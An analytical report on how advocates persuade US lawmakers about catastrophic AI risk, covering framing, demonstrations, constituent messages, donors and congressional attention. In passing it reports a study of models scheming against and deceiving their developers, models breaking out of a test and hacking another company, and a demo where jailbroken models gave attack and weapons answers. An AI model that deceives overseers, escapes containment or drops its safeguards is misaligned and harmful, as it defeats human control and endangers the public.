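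Schiff and Schiff followed up their emails with a survey, published in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff 2026). In it, 73 percent of respondents called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, with Democrats and Republicans only six points apart. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and just 129 offices answered, about 2 percent of those invited. People who care about AI were probably more likely to reply.

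The same researchers' case studies of state laws are more helpful for choosing an argument. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. An opponent called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The Republican sponsor then shifted to transparency, arguing that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and the amended bill passed unanimously. In Colorado in 2021, a bill on insurers' use of AI stayed focused on racial discrimination and passed on a party-line vote. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that bipartisan action is more likely when advocates present AI as creating a new problem than when they present it as worsening one the parties already fight over.

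If this finding is right, the catastrophic-risk argument has an advantage its supporters rarely mention, because it isn't an issue that voters have associated with one party for decades. The finding also complicates the advice to start with more immediate harms, since some of those are already associated with a party.

### Names, comparisons and demonstrations

Most of the evidence on particular arguments is testimony from people who have used them. García Martínez advises against opening with a bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and a policy adviser at an advocacy group has little authority on that question. Instead, she quotes the 2023 statement on extinction risk and hands over the list of signatories, which includes the heads of the leading AI companies. She explains who two of the signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are. She then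 asks what could have worried the people building the technology, which leads into a discussion of how they build it.

Some independent evidence suggests that a list that includes both professors and chief executives works across parties. When Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators to rank seven sources of advice, both parties put academics second on AI's ethical and social implications, while Republicans ranked private companies far higher than Democrats did.

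But opponents can easily contest an argument that relies on experts' authority. On the blog of Leicht, who writes about AI politics, a reader recalled that in the 1963 congressional debate over the nuclear test ban treaty, equally credentialed scientists contradicted those who favoured the ban, which damaged the supporters' standing as objective experts. House members heard a milder disagreement in April 2026, at a roundtable described in Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI was going to kill us, but then urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously. An advocate with a modest request can succeed despite that kind of disagreement, but one asking for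 a ban on superintelligence probably can't.

Comparisons with other industries are easier for legislators to follow. Engineers must show that a bridge can hold several times its expected load, drug companies must pass several phases of trials, and regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, so AI developers should have to show that their systems are safe too. García Martínez says that lawmakers usually understand this, and that the main danger is spending the meeting talking about bridges. A legislator who thinks drug approval is already too slow will take the comparison as a warning against regulating AI the same way. A better-informed one may ask what the test would be, since engineers know how to test a bridge but there is no agreed way to show that a very capable AI system will stay under control. The analogy is therefore more useful for arguing that developers should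 have to prove their systems are safe than for defending any particular bill.

Examples of models misbehaving do more to explain loss of control. García Martínez uses a 2024 study of models that scheme against the people directing them, by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Her listeners were often very surprised that no engineer had programmed this behaviour. She prepares them with the line "AI is grown, not built", which is short enough for a politician to repeat to a colleague. She also warns that some people assume a system must be conscious or evil to scheme, when it only has to infer that deceiving its developers would serve its goal. Sceptics could answer that researchers had contrived these situations, but that became harder to argue in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Within days,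 a Democrat and a Republican unveiled a House bill to let the government order dangerous models shut down, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

Live demonstrations seem to produce the strongest immediate reactions. On 22 April 2026, researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre let House members question "jailbroken" AI models, which lack the usual safeguards. For *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI*, Nickel (2026) spoke to members as they came out. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, had asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Gabe Evans of Colorado said that models without safeguards had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. The researchers also described asking two models to plan an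 attack on the country's 250th anniversary celebrations in Washington. The model with safeguards refused, and the one without them gave step-by-step instructions. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, members told reporters that the session made them feel new urgency about regulating AI.

A fast answer may not be workable, and a member at a keyboard has no way to tell. The session also covered only misuse, so it would not have taught members why a system might resist its own developers.

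The committee's next demonstration shows how much depends on who gives it. In May, Anthropic executives showed the same committee how the company's Mythos model finds and reasons through software vulnerabilities, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). A committee aide told CyberScoop that the demonstration had reinforced the urgency of getting the most advanced American models to federal agencies before adversaries exploited the same flaws. Garbarino made the same argument in June, in remarks published as the House Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026): "We need access to these frontier models to be able to protect our systems". Within about two months, one demonstration had contributed to calls for guardrails and another to calls for faster adoption, so presenters who alarm a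 committee without offering a proposal leave the next presenter to supply one.

### Whether to lead with extinction

Advocates disagree about how bluntly to describe the danger of AI. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners are likely to dismiss someone who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, and to take seriously someone who treats it as an obvious threat.

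A second premise is that listeners notice when advocates hide their real concern. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote, warns that people who fear extinction but talk about job losses or data centres' water use will sound "off" to listeners, who are good at spotting games. ControlAI agrees, and García Martínez gives every party the same message because lawmakers will notice if it changes with the audience.

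The last premise is that the argument an advocate makes determines what a legislator asks for. A senator who has heard only about bioweapons will ask for protection against bioweapons. An advocate who returns a year later with a bigger worry has to explain why they didn't raise it before.

Some advocates, however, think legislators have too little time and too many petitioners to get past an opening that sounds like science fiction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Britain's AI bill has stalled and the EU has weakened its AI Act after years in which safety advocates talked mainly about catastrophe. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for starting with harms voters already feel, since politicians respond to voters. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says caring about those harms "doesn't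 mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the Terminator films. In a forum discussion titled *AI pause governance advocacy might be net negative*, one side held that advocates who overstate threats without expertise lose credibility when they talk about real ones. A participant replied that once policymakers have come asking, playing down the danger only makes them less worried.

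Advocates usually compromise by framing AI safety as national security. Sometimes they are sincere, but the framing fails as a disguise. Leicht imagines Paul, a "head of AI security", making the arguments that Saul, a "head of AI safety", has made for years, and predicts that Congress will soon ask Paul what the difference is. Security audiences may be open to the safety arguments without the disguise. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that respondents were very confident AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though it surveyed practitioners in the field, not a sample of legislators.

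The available evidence rules out only the extreme positions. ControlAI's British signatures show that legislators will sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI never offered a comparable group a milder statement, which might have attracted 50 signatures or 300. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026, his warning was about as blunt as a warning can be, and *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described the alarm it caused in Congress. But Coxon was an insider who gave up his job weeks after a real incident, so an advocate who uses the same words may not have the same effect.

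The claim that arguments determine requests has better support. In September, Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said in a post quoted by Semafor that he was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Those who favour starting with nearer dangers can point out that these threats got a powerful Republican involved. Soares's side can answer that Cruz's description left out loss of control. Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on whether a narrow law would lead to a broader one or use up Congress's interest in AI safety.

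An experiment could settle part of this. An organisation would randomly assign similar offices an opening about extinction, biological weapons or a familiar harm such as deepfakes, keeping the messenger and the final request the same. It would count the meetings accepted and, six months later, the offices that had sponsored or edited a bill. If the milder openings led to more meetings but no more work on bills, Soares's case would be much stronger. If they led to more of both, he would be wrong about persuasion, though perhaps still right about honesty. To test whether holding back damages trust, the organisation would have to raise loss of control with every office at a second meeting and see which ones stopped replying.

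Until someone runs it, it makes sense for advocates to choose the argument that fits their request. An advocate who wants developers to test whether their models can help with biological weapons can make a complete and honest case from misuse alone. An advocate asking for limits on superintelligence has to discuss loss of control, because the proposal makes no sense without it. It isn't dishonest to start with a hacking incident and bring up loss of control ten minutes later, but leaving it out entirely when it is the reason for the meeting is close to dishonest. Soares's advice to speak with confidence also seems sound, but treating the danger as obvious is riskier because it may discourage doubtful staffers from voicing their doubts.

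### The objections, and what 2026 did to them

The incidents of 2026 most weakened the objection that today's chatbots are unimpressive. A British staffer once told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" García Martínez conceded that the usual reply, a concrete example of something alarming, only partly worked. Legislators have since watched models find security flaws, and many now use AI themselves. In a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27 percent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). But an aide who relies on an AI system every day, while aware that it is capable, may find it harder to imagine as a threat.

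Some legislators trust company boards to stop anything too dangerous. García Martínez responds by asking whether boards always work perfectly, and says most people see the problem at once. A fuller reply is that even a perfect board controls only one company and knows its rivals will carry on. That reply became much easier to make in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly urged AI companies to slow down together. He would hardly need to do so if each board could handle the danger alone.

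The suspicion that companies exaggerate the danger to attract investment has been more persistent. Advocates answer that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees gave up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. This is good evidence of their motives, but it doesn't show that their warnings are accurate. A company also has little to gain from admitting that its models hacked somebody, so the July disclosure was hard to dismiss as marketing. Still, companies that warn about their models also sell them, and none of this rebuts some legislators' suspicion that the leading firms want rules their smaller competitors can't afford.

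Others accept that AI has done damage but regard extinction as speculation. The incidents weakened this view but didn't refute it, because escaping a test environment is far short of causing human extinction. Sanger and Volz observed in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that many computer scientists still thought the warnings were overinflated. An advocate does better to claim only what the incident showed, that developers can fail to contain their own systems, and to ask for a measure that would be worth having even if the sceptics are right.

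Defeatism is harder to argue with because defeatists often agree about the danger. Some British legislators asked how anyone could manage AI when governments had failed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. García Martínez argues instead that the time to act is before a technology's release, because nobody can uninvent it afterwards. At the April demonstration, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said most of the tools he saw were "readily off-the-shelf". That supports both views, since a law passed now would come too late for those tools but not for their successors.

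The incidents did little to weaken the objection that China will not stop. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned on 13 September 2026, at the height of the alarm, that emergency regulation would mean "we will lose the race to China", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The same week, President Trump told a reporter that he was not worried about human extinction from AI, only about losing to China.

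Advocates usually reply that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control. This is logically sound, but it persuades only people who already believe control could be lost, and those who raise China mostly don't. A second reply is to negotiate. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for urgent talks with Beijing on guardrails and testing, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. This answers the objection directly, but it asks legislators to take the risk that China won't comply. The third is to choose a measure that slows American companies very little, such as testing for biological weapons or a duty to report incidents. This concedes the most to the objection and probably works best with Republicans. Some of them don't share Johnson's view anyway. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, for example, wanted a special session on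 AI. The new Democratic majorities will still have to get a bill past Trump.

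## Weighing voters, money and lobbying against what an office says

An aide can find all those replies convincing and still advise the member to do nothing, because the member also answers to voters, donors and organised interests. Asking offices how much each of these matters is of limited use, because staffers nearly always say that constituents come first and few will admit that a donation changed their minds. Political scientists have learned more by changing what an office hears, or who it hears from, and recording what the office does next. Their experiments covered other subjects, such as smoking, bullying and a toxic chemical, so some results apply to AI better than others.

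### When constituents write or call

Two field experiments have measured whether messages from constituents change legislators' votes, and Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University worked on both. The first, published in 2009, took place during a coalition's campaign for smoke-free workplace bills in New Hampshire. Randomly chosen state legislators received emails from constituents supporting the bills, and the rest did not. The emails raised support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points, as Bergan recounts in *Seeking Policy Impact?* (2023). Legislators received only about three emails each on average, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post that reviews this research partly with AI safety in mind.

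*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) tested whether phone calls from voters affect how legislators vote. In 2011, a Michigan coalition was campaigning for a bill to make every public school adopt an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned voters, described the bill and offered to connect those who agreed with it directly to their legislator. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned each legislator a target of 0, 22, 33 or 65 of these calls over two weeks. On the final vote, legislators assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than those assigned none. Raising the target from 22 calls to 65 made no detectable difference.

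The small size of the districts helps explain these large effects. Each New Hampshire legislator represents about 3,000 people, while a member of the US House represents about 760,000. In proportion to population, three emails to a New Hampshire legislator are equivalent to about 760 to a House member. *Writing Your Representatives* cites an estimate that members of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, and they probably receive more now. An AI safety group whose supporters send a House member a dozen emails should not expect an effect close to 20 points.

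Bergan (2015) would expect smaller effects on publicised and polarising issues, because the anti-bullying bill got little press coverage and the parties had no clear positions on it. AI safety was much more like that bill in early 2023 than it is now. The results probably apply best to an obscure measure, such as an amendment on incident reporting, and worst to a ban on superintelligence, which is likely to draw heavy coverage and organised opposition.

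*Writing Your Representatives* estimates how many constituent messages it takes to change the outcome of one vote. Its model starts with effects smaller than Bergan's, scales them by population and doubles the number of messages needed because Congress gets more attention than a state legislature. The median estimate for Congress is 2.2 million messages, with a range from 810,000 to 17 million, compared with 17,000 for Michigan. A campaign of 19,000 messages would have about a 1 percent chance of changing a vote in Congress. These figures are rough, as the post acknowledges. A more basic problem is that the model covers only votes, and most bills never get one. Neither experiment measured whether constituents can persuade a member to sponsor a bill or press a chair for a markup.

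Many AI safety letters don't mention a bill. When *Writing Your Representatives* appeared, ControlAI's form letter and the letter on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both expressed concern about extinction without referring to any legislation. In interviews for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018), staffers described logging every call, email and letter in a database by issue and position. They often include the tallies for and against a bill in their advice on how to vote, and some offices review the week's most common subjects with the member. A general letter about AI may help get the subject into that review, but it can't add to the tally on any bill.

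The content of a message matters too. Bergan and two colleagues asked elected local officials to judge a hypothetical email about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the writer rated the writer as less informed, less sincere and less representative of the community. When the email summarised and cited a study, they were more willing to accept that the writer understood the issue, and their other ratings did not fall. AI safety campaigners can easily copy this by having constituents cite a specific incident or test result. But the email was hypothetical, and officials who think better of a writer may still not vote the way the writer wants.

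### Getting constituents to act

A campaign has to persuade its supporters to write before any of this can matter, and one experiment suggests that warning them about extinction could make that harder. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes how Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline worked with an environmental organisation to email 101,451 people about climate change. Some got the organisation's usual message, while others got an extra paragraph about the threat to their food supply or their own health. Both paragraphs made readers more concerned but reduced the number who signed a petition, by 15 percent for the food message and 13 percent for the health message. Levine and Kline's explanation is that thinking about a personal loss makes people more protective of their own time and money.

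If AI works the same way, a warning that superintelligence could kill the reader might poll well but prompt little action. This is uncertain, because dying from AI is a stranger and more distant idea than higher food prices, and people who join an AI safety mailing list have usually accepted that idea already. Still, the result means that a group should test its appeals by counting letters sent rather than asking readers how worried they feel.

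There are cheaper ways to get more members to take part. Hahrie Han, a political scientist, divided 3,750 members of a healthcare group into three and emailed them asking them to sign a pledge. Of those who got a standard email, 3.7 percent signed, compared with 8.9 percent when the email mentioned the member's past contact with the group and 11 percent when it quoted the member's own earlier words. In another of Han's experiments, phone calls that mentioned members' past participation and asked for their advice raised attendance at an event from 1.4 to 11 percent. These findings should apply fairly well to other causes, since they concern how an organisation treats its members. Magee, who runs an education advocacy group, draws the same lesson for campaigns in general.

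### What offices believe their voters want

Legislators can follow public opinion only if they know what it is. In 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session of the state legislature. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for each district. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

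The comparison may understate the effect, because legislators who got the results could have told colleagues who didn't, and any influence on those colleagues would shrink the difference between the two groups. A reanalysis by Alexander Coppock allowed for this and found a total effect nearly twice as large. He then reported, in a correction to *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2016), that a coding error had made two of the reanalysis's figures wrong, so the larger estimate is unreliable. Spillover is still possible, and the British experience of legislators recruiting one another suggests that it matters for AI.

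Congressional offices seem to need this kind of information badly. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors and got 101 responses from 91 offices. More than 80 percent of respondents said that constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important in their advice. The researchers also asked them to estimate what share of their constituents supported five policies, then compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys.

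The staffers estimated public support poorly on all five policies. Ninety-one percent underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, while nearly every Republican overestimated it. Staffers with long experience in Congress were no more accurate, and a close election mostly made no difference either.

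Staffers' own opinions did make a difference. On each policy, the errors of staffers who favoured it and those who opposed it differed by 17 to 36 points, in the direction of each group's own position. Staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other membership groups also made larger errors, although that is only a correlation.

Only 9.6 percent of those invited took part, Democratic offices were somewhat overrepresented, and AI was not one of the five policies. Congress had recently considered legislation on all five, so staffers had good reason to know what voters thought. They have had less time to learn what voters think about AI, so their errors there could well be larger. But many voters have yet to form firm views about frontier models, so there is less settled opinion for staffers to misjudge.

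An aide who says "our voters don't care about this" or "our voters are terrified" is partly reporting their own view. It is worth asking what the office bases the claim on. The answer may be a count of emails, a town hall or nothing in particular. It may also be a group that the office approached itself. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, found that congressional offices seek out stakeholders' opinions as well as respond to incoming messages.

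The New Mexico result suggests that advocacy groups should bring a poll of the member's own district. Offices will be more suspicious of an advocacy group's poll than of an academic survey, so the group should ask neutral questions and share their full wording. It must also be ready for the poll to show that the district disagrees with it, because the legislators in Butler and Nickerson's study moved towards their constituents' opinion, whatever it was.

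### What the public thought about AI in 2026

National opinion on AI is easier to find. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing "too fast". It also describes the public as overwhelmingly in favour of making human control of AI a government priority. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for frontier developers, told AP that public engagement was one reason she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier.

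The 64 percent figure is useful to advocates, but they can easily overstate what it shows. The poll took place in the same month as Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down, so some of the concern may fade. The figure also doesn't measure salience, meaning how much AI matters to voters compared with prices, healthcare or immigration. A member who agrees with the 64 percent might still expect to lose no votes by ignoring them.

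"Too fast" also covers several complaints that call for different laws. A person who fears losing a job to AI may want retraining or limits on automation. Someone whose electricity bill has gone up may want the data center's owner to pay for the new power lines. Neither is asking for tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and neither would be helped by them. Local opposition to data centers is especially hard to read as support for AI safety, because people can object to noise, water use or the price of power without having an opinion about superintelligence. Stopping a data center might slow AI development a little, but a member who helps stop one hasn't committed to anything on frontier models.

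Legislators can easily respond to the popular complaints alone. In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that, in AP's summary, asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI. None of those five items requires anyone to test a frontier model or keep it under control. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that the incoming Democratic majorities might do well to align their proposals with the framework. He doubted that the result would satisfy all their constituents' concerns, but it could let many members say they had acted on AI.

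An advocate needs polling that names the measure and its cost. "Should the government be able to delay the release of a powerful AI model until independent experts have tested it, even if this slows American companies?" is much closer to what a member would be voting on. If support in the member's district holds up when the question includes the best opposing argument, the office has evidence that the 64 percent figure doesn't provide.

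Some groups are trying to turn general unease into demands on Congress. AP reported that an organisation called Irreplaceable had begun a seven-figure campaign in early December to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign. Irreplaceable's executive director, Phil Aroneanu, expects resistance in Congress to break "dramatically". He has an interest in saying so, and the campaign is too new to have results.

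### Donors and access

The effect of campaign contributions is difficult to study because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them and might have met them anyway. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem by working with CREDO Action, a liberal group campaigning for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO emailed 191 House offices asking each to meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. In a random third of the emails, CREDO called them "local campaign donors", and in the others, which were otherwise identical, it called them "local constituents".

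| Most senior person the office made available | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Anyone from deputy chief of staff or legislative director up | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were not much more likely to get a meeting, and the small difference in the last row could easily be chance, but they were more likely to be offered the member or chief of staff. The percentages for those offers rest on small numbers, about 8 of 64 offices for donors and 3 of 127 for constituents. Kalla and Broockman calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, but its exact size is uncertain. The emails never said that anyone had given money to the member, so offices may have been hoping for a future donation. They may also have taken the word "donors"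 to mean that the group cared more about the bill.

This result should apply reasonably well to AI, because the same kinds of schedulers and chiefs of staff handle requests on every subject. Senior aides may be more willing to meet in the first place, since they have more reason to discuss AI in 2026 than they had to discuss a chemical in 2013. An AI company's executives and a safety group's wealthy supporters can both expect better access than a graduate student with the same argument. If a donor arranged or attended a meeting, the chief of staff's presence is therefore weaker evidence of interest in AI safety.

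Access still doesn't guarantee a vote. Only nine members cosponsored the chemical bill during the study, and the share was the same in both groups. With so few, the experiment couldn't have detected a modest effect.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues tested whether contributors also change minds. Because staffers would be reluctant to admit it, the researchers used a list experiment. Half of the respondents saw a list of four kinds of people, including a business representative and a staffer from the other party, and said how many, but not which, had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". The average count was 2.84 with four items and 3.30 with five, so about 45 percent of staffers must have counted the contributors.

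The sample behind that figure was so small that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from below zero to about 98 percent. Also, a staffer who learned something from a contributor may have learned it because the contributor knew the subject. The result is compatible with money buying influence, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Lobbyists, companies and their employees

Expertise alone may sway legislators less than lobbyists hope. Adam Zelizer, who ran the briefing experiment in a Southern legislature, later worked with two colleagues and three lobbyists on four more experiments in two state legislatures. The lobbyists offered policy expertise on pending bills to randomly chosen legislators. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that this had no significant effect on the legislators' positions. But the lobbyists made contact only once or twice, and people who work in lobbying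 say a lobbyist's value comes from relationships built over years. The Center for AI Policy had edits accepted after repeated meetings with the same aides, which fits that view but can't confirm it.

Companies have an advantage that doesn't depend on money or expert knowledge, because staffers are more likely to see letters from their employees as representative of constituents' opinions. In a second experiment, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked the senior staffers to imagine receiving letters about a pending bill, and randomly varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large company based in the constituency, 62 percent of staffers considered the letters very or somewhat representative. The figure was 34 percent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 percent for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. More than a third of those asked about the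 nonprofit's letters considered them not representative at all.

Each group contained only 17 to 36 staffers, and the letters were hypothetical, which made them easier to dismiss than real ones. Still, the order is bad news for AI safety groups, whose letters mostly come from members of nonprofits. A technology company can ask employees at a local office or data center to write, and a legislator's staff may treat their letters as representing the district. A safety group might narrow the gap by asking supporters to write about their own work. A nurse, a water engineer or a bank's security officer can describe what an AI-assisted attack would do to a local employer in terms that a national organisation can't supply. No experiment has tested this approach for AI.

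### Political committees

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate with them. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a pro-industry super PAC network, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

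The donors announced these sums themselves, and announcing a sum can be part of the strategy. Federal Election Commission filings are the better source for what a super PAC has raised and spent. Kalla and Broockman cite an estimate that congressional campaigns spent $3.7 billion in the 2012 cycle. A hundred million dollars is less than 3 percent of that, but a committee can concentrate it on a few primaries, where a million dollars can have a large effect.

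Leading the Future can affect an office without defeating many candidates. The prospect of its advertisements may be enough to put a chief of staff off having the member sponsor a frontier AI bill. This deterrence is hard to observe because the result is a bill that nobody introduced, and none of the experiments measured it. Election results are a poor substitute, because a committee that backs candidates who were going to win anyway will have an impressive record, while one that takes on difficult races may have a bad record despite shifting many votes. A committee's advertisements also may not mention AI.

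Research on lobbying in general is no more conclusive. *Writing Your Representatives* points to *Lobbying and Policy Change*, which found that neither lobbying budgets nor political committees' spending predicted who won. The book questions this finding, because opposing groups may cancel each other out. If so, a political committee for AI safety might achieve a lot just by convincing members that they would have help if the industry attacked them.

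When an office says that "the politics are difficult", it helps to ask whose opposition it means. An office that fears voters may respond to a district poll, but one that fears a political committee's advertisements is more likely to respond to allies in the district, or to a colleague who sponsored a similar bill and was re-elected.

### Fellows paid for by philanthropists

Outside donors can also fund people who work in an office. The Horizon Institute, which places fellows in both parties' offices, received much of its early funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, mainly finance. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of research on catastrophic risks from AI.

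Politico drew wide attention to the arrangement in October 2023. Critics told the publication that a billionaire's foundation with ties to leading AI companies was placing people where Congress writes its AI rules. They feared that the fellows would shift attention from harms such as bias to speculative long-term dangers, and that the resulting rules, such as licences for developers, would favour the companies already ahead. Horizon replied that it did not use its fellowships to pursue a policy agenda.

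The critics are right that it matters who pays a fellow's salary. A funder can have influence without giving orders, by choosing a programme whose applicants already share its concerns. If fellows resemble the senior staffers in the 2016 survey, their own opinions will also affect what they tell a member about the voters. But the charge assumes that offices are passive. A member's office decides whether to take a fellow and what the fellow works on, and the member can ignore the advice. An office that turned fellows away might also rely more on the companies that an AI law would regulate.

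An opponent can use a fellow's funding to discredit a bill, and can do so more easily if the fellow was its main author and the office never mentioned who paid for the position. An advocate who shares a funder with the fellow should tell the office that at the start. It also helps if a permanent staffer, preferably the legislative director, can explain and defend the text without the fellow present.

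## Measuring a change in Congress's attention, 2023 to 2026

An aide who is unsure about an AI bill will usually look at what other offices are doing. Backing the bill is easier when party leaders are talking about AI than when Congress seems to have moved on. Congress became alarmed about advanced AI in 2023 and again in 2026. The first alarm faded within about a year without producing a binding federal safety law, so anyone planning for the Congress that opens in January needs a way to tell whether the second will last.

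### What to count, and how each count misleads

Hearings are the easiest thing to count, but many hearings on AI have nothing to do with catastrophe. Akin Gump's *Congressional Committees Continue AI Hearings in 2024* (2024) describes two that Senate committees held on the same day that January, one about customer service in government and the other about the future of journalism. According to the Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*, at least eight committees held AI hearings within six months, apparently in 2025, on subjects including school education, trade secrets and data centers' power consumption. A count that included such hearings would be high even in months when few members were discussing loss of control.

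Hearings also depend on committee chairs, so a low count may reflect the priorities of a few people. The day after Coxon's resignation, Common Dreams quoted a critic who pointed out that the Senate Commerce Committee, which is in charge of technology policy, had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. Its chair, Ted Cruz, was negotiating an AI safety bill that same week.

Bill counts are also misleading because they start again from zero with each new Congress. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, lists a September 2024 headline that put the number of AI bills in Congress at more than 120. The Federal Bar Association's article cites a tally of 22 by mid-June, apparently of the following year. The first total built up over about 20 months, or about six bills a month, and the second over less than six months, or about four a month. The two tallies may also have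 defined an AI bill differently, and neither separates bills on frontier models from bills on deepfakes.

Members' public statements are closer to what an advocate wants to know. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong forum post, used one AI model to search for every member's statements on AI and another to score them. The scores measured how seriously each member takes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and how much the member worries about a threat to humanity. Roughly 20 members took AGI seriously. For 151 others, the search found no substantial quotes about AI.

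The author checked many of the quotes and found few errors, but calls the scores noisy. The survey is a single snapshot, so it can't show a change. It costs only about $300 to run, so an organisation could repeat it every quarter. It would have to keep the same models and prompts, because changing them might also shift the scores.

Letters show members acting together, but the number of signatures depends heavily on how mild the request is. A signature from a party leader or committee chair often matters more than twenty from junior members.

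A better measure would be the number of different members who mention loss of control, superintelligence or extinction in hearings and floor speeches each quarter, divided by the days in session. Counting members instead of mentions, which none of these tallies does, prevents one enthusiast from dominating the total. The tallies also don't adjust for the uneven calendar. When Congress returned on 14 September 2026, the House had just four legislative days left before the election, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

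### 2023 to early 2025: from doomsday to competition

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, promoted discussion of catastrophic AI risk in 2023. He organised three closed briefings for all senators and nine AI Insight Forums with outside experts, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. One forum that December was devoted to "doomsday scenarios". Sceptics also attended. Hodan Omaar, from the think tank that Robert Atkinson founded, submitted a statement tracing most such scenarios to the hypothetical development of "God-like AI".

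Blumenthal's subcommittee, which had questioned Altman in May, heard from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in July. He compared AI to an alien civilisation that had emailed to announce its arrival and received an out-of-office reply. He told the senators, "Fortunately, humanity is now back in the office", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington rushing to put guardrails on AI*.

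Congress's attention to human survival did not last long. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate report on AI largely sidestepped the threat. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) found only "a handful of lawmakers" planning to press the issue that June. Ordinary turnover can end concern held by so few people, and one of them, the Utah Republican Mitt Romney, left the Senate the following January.

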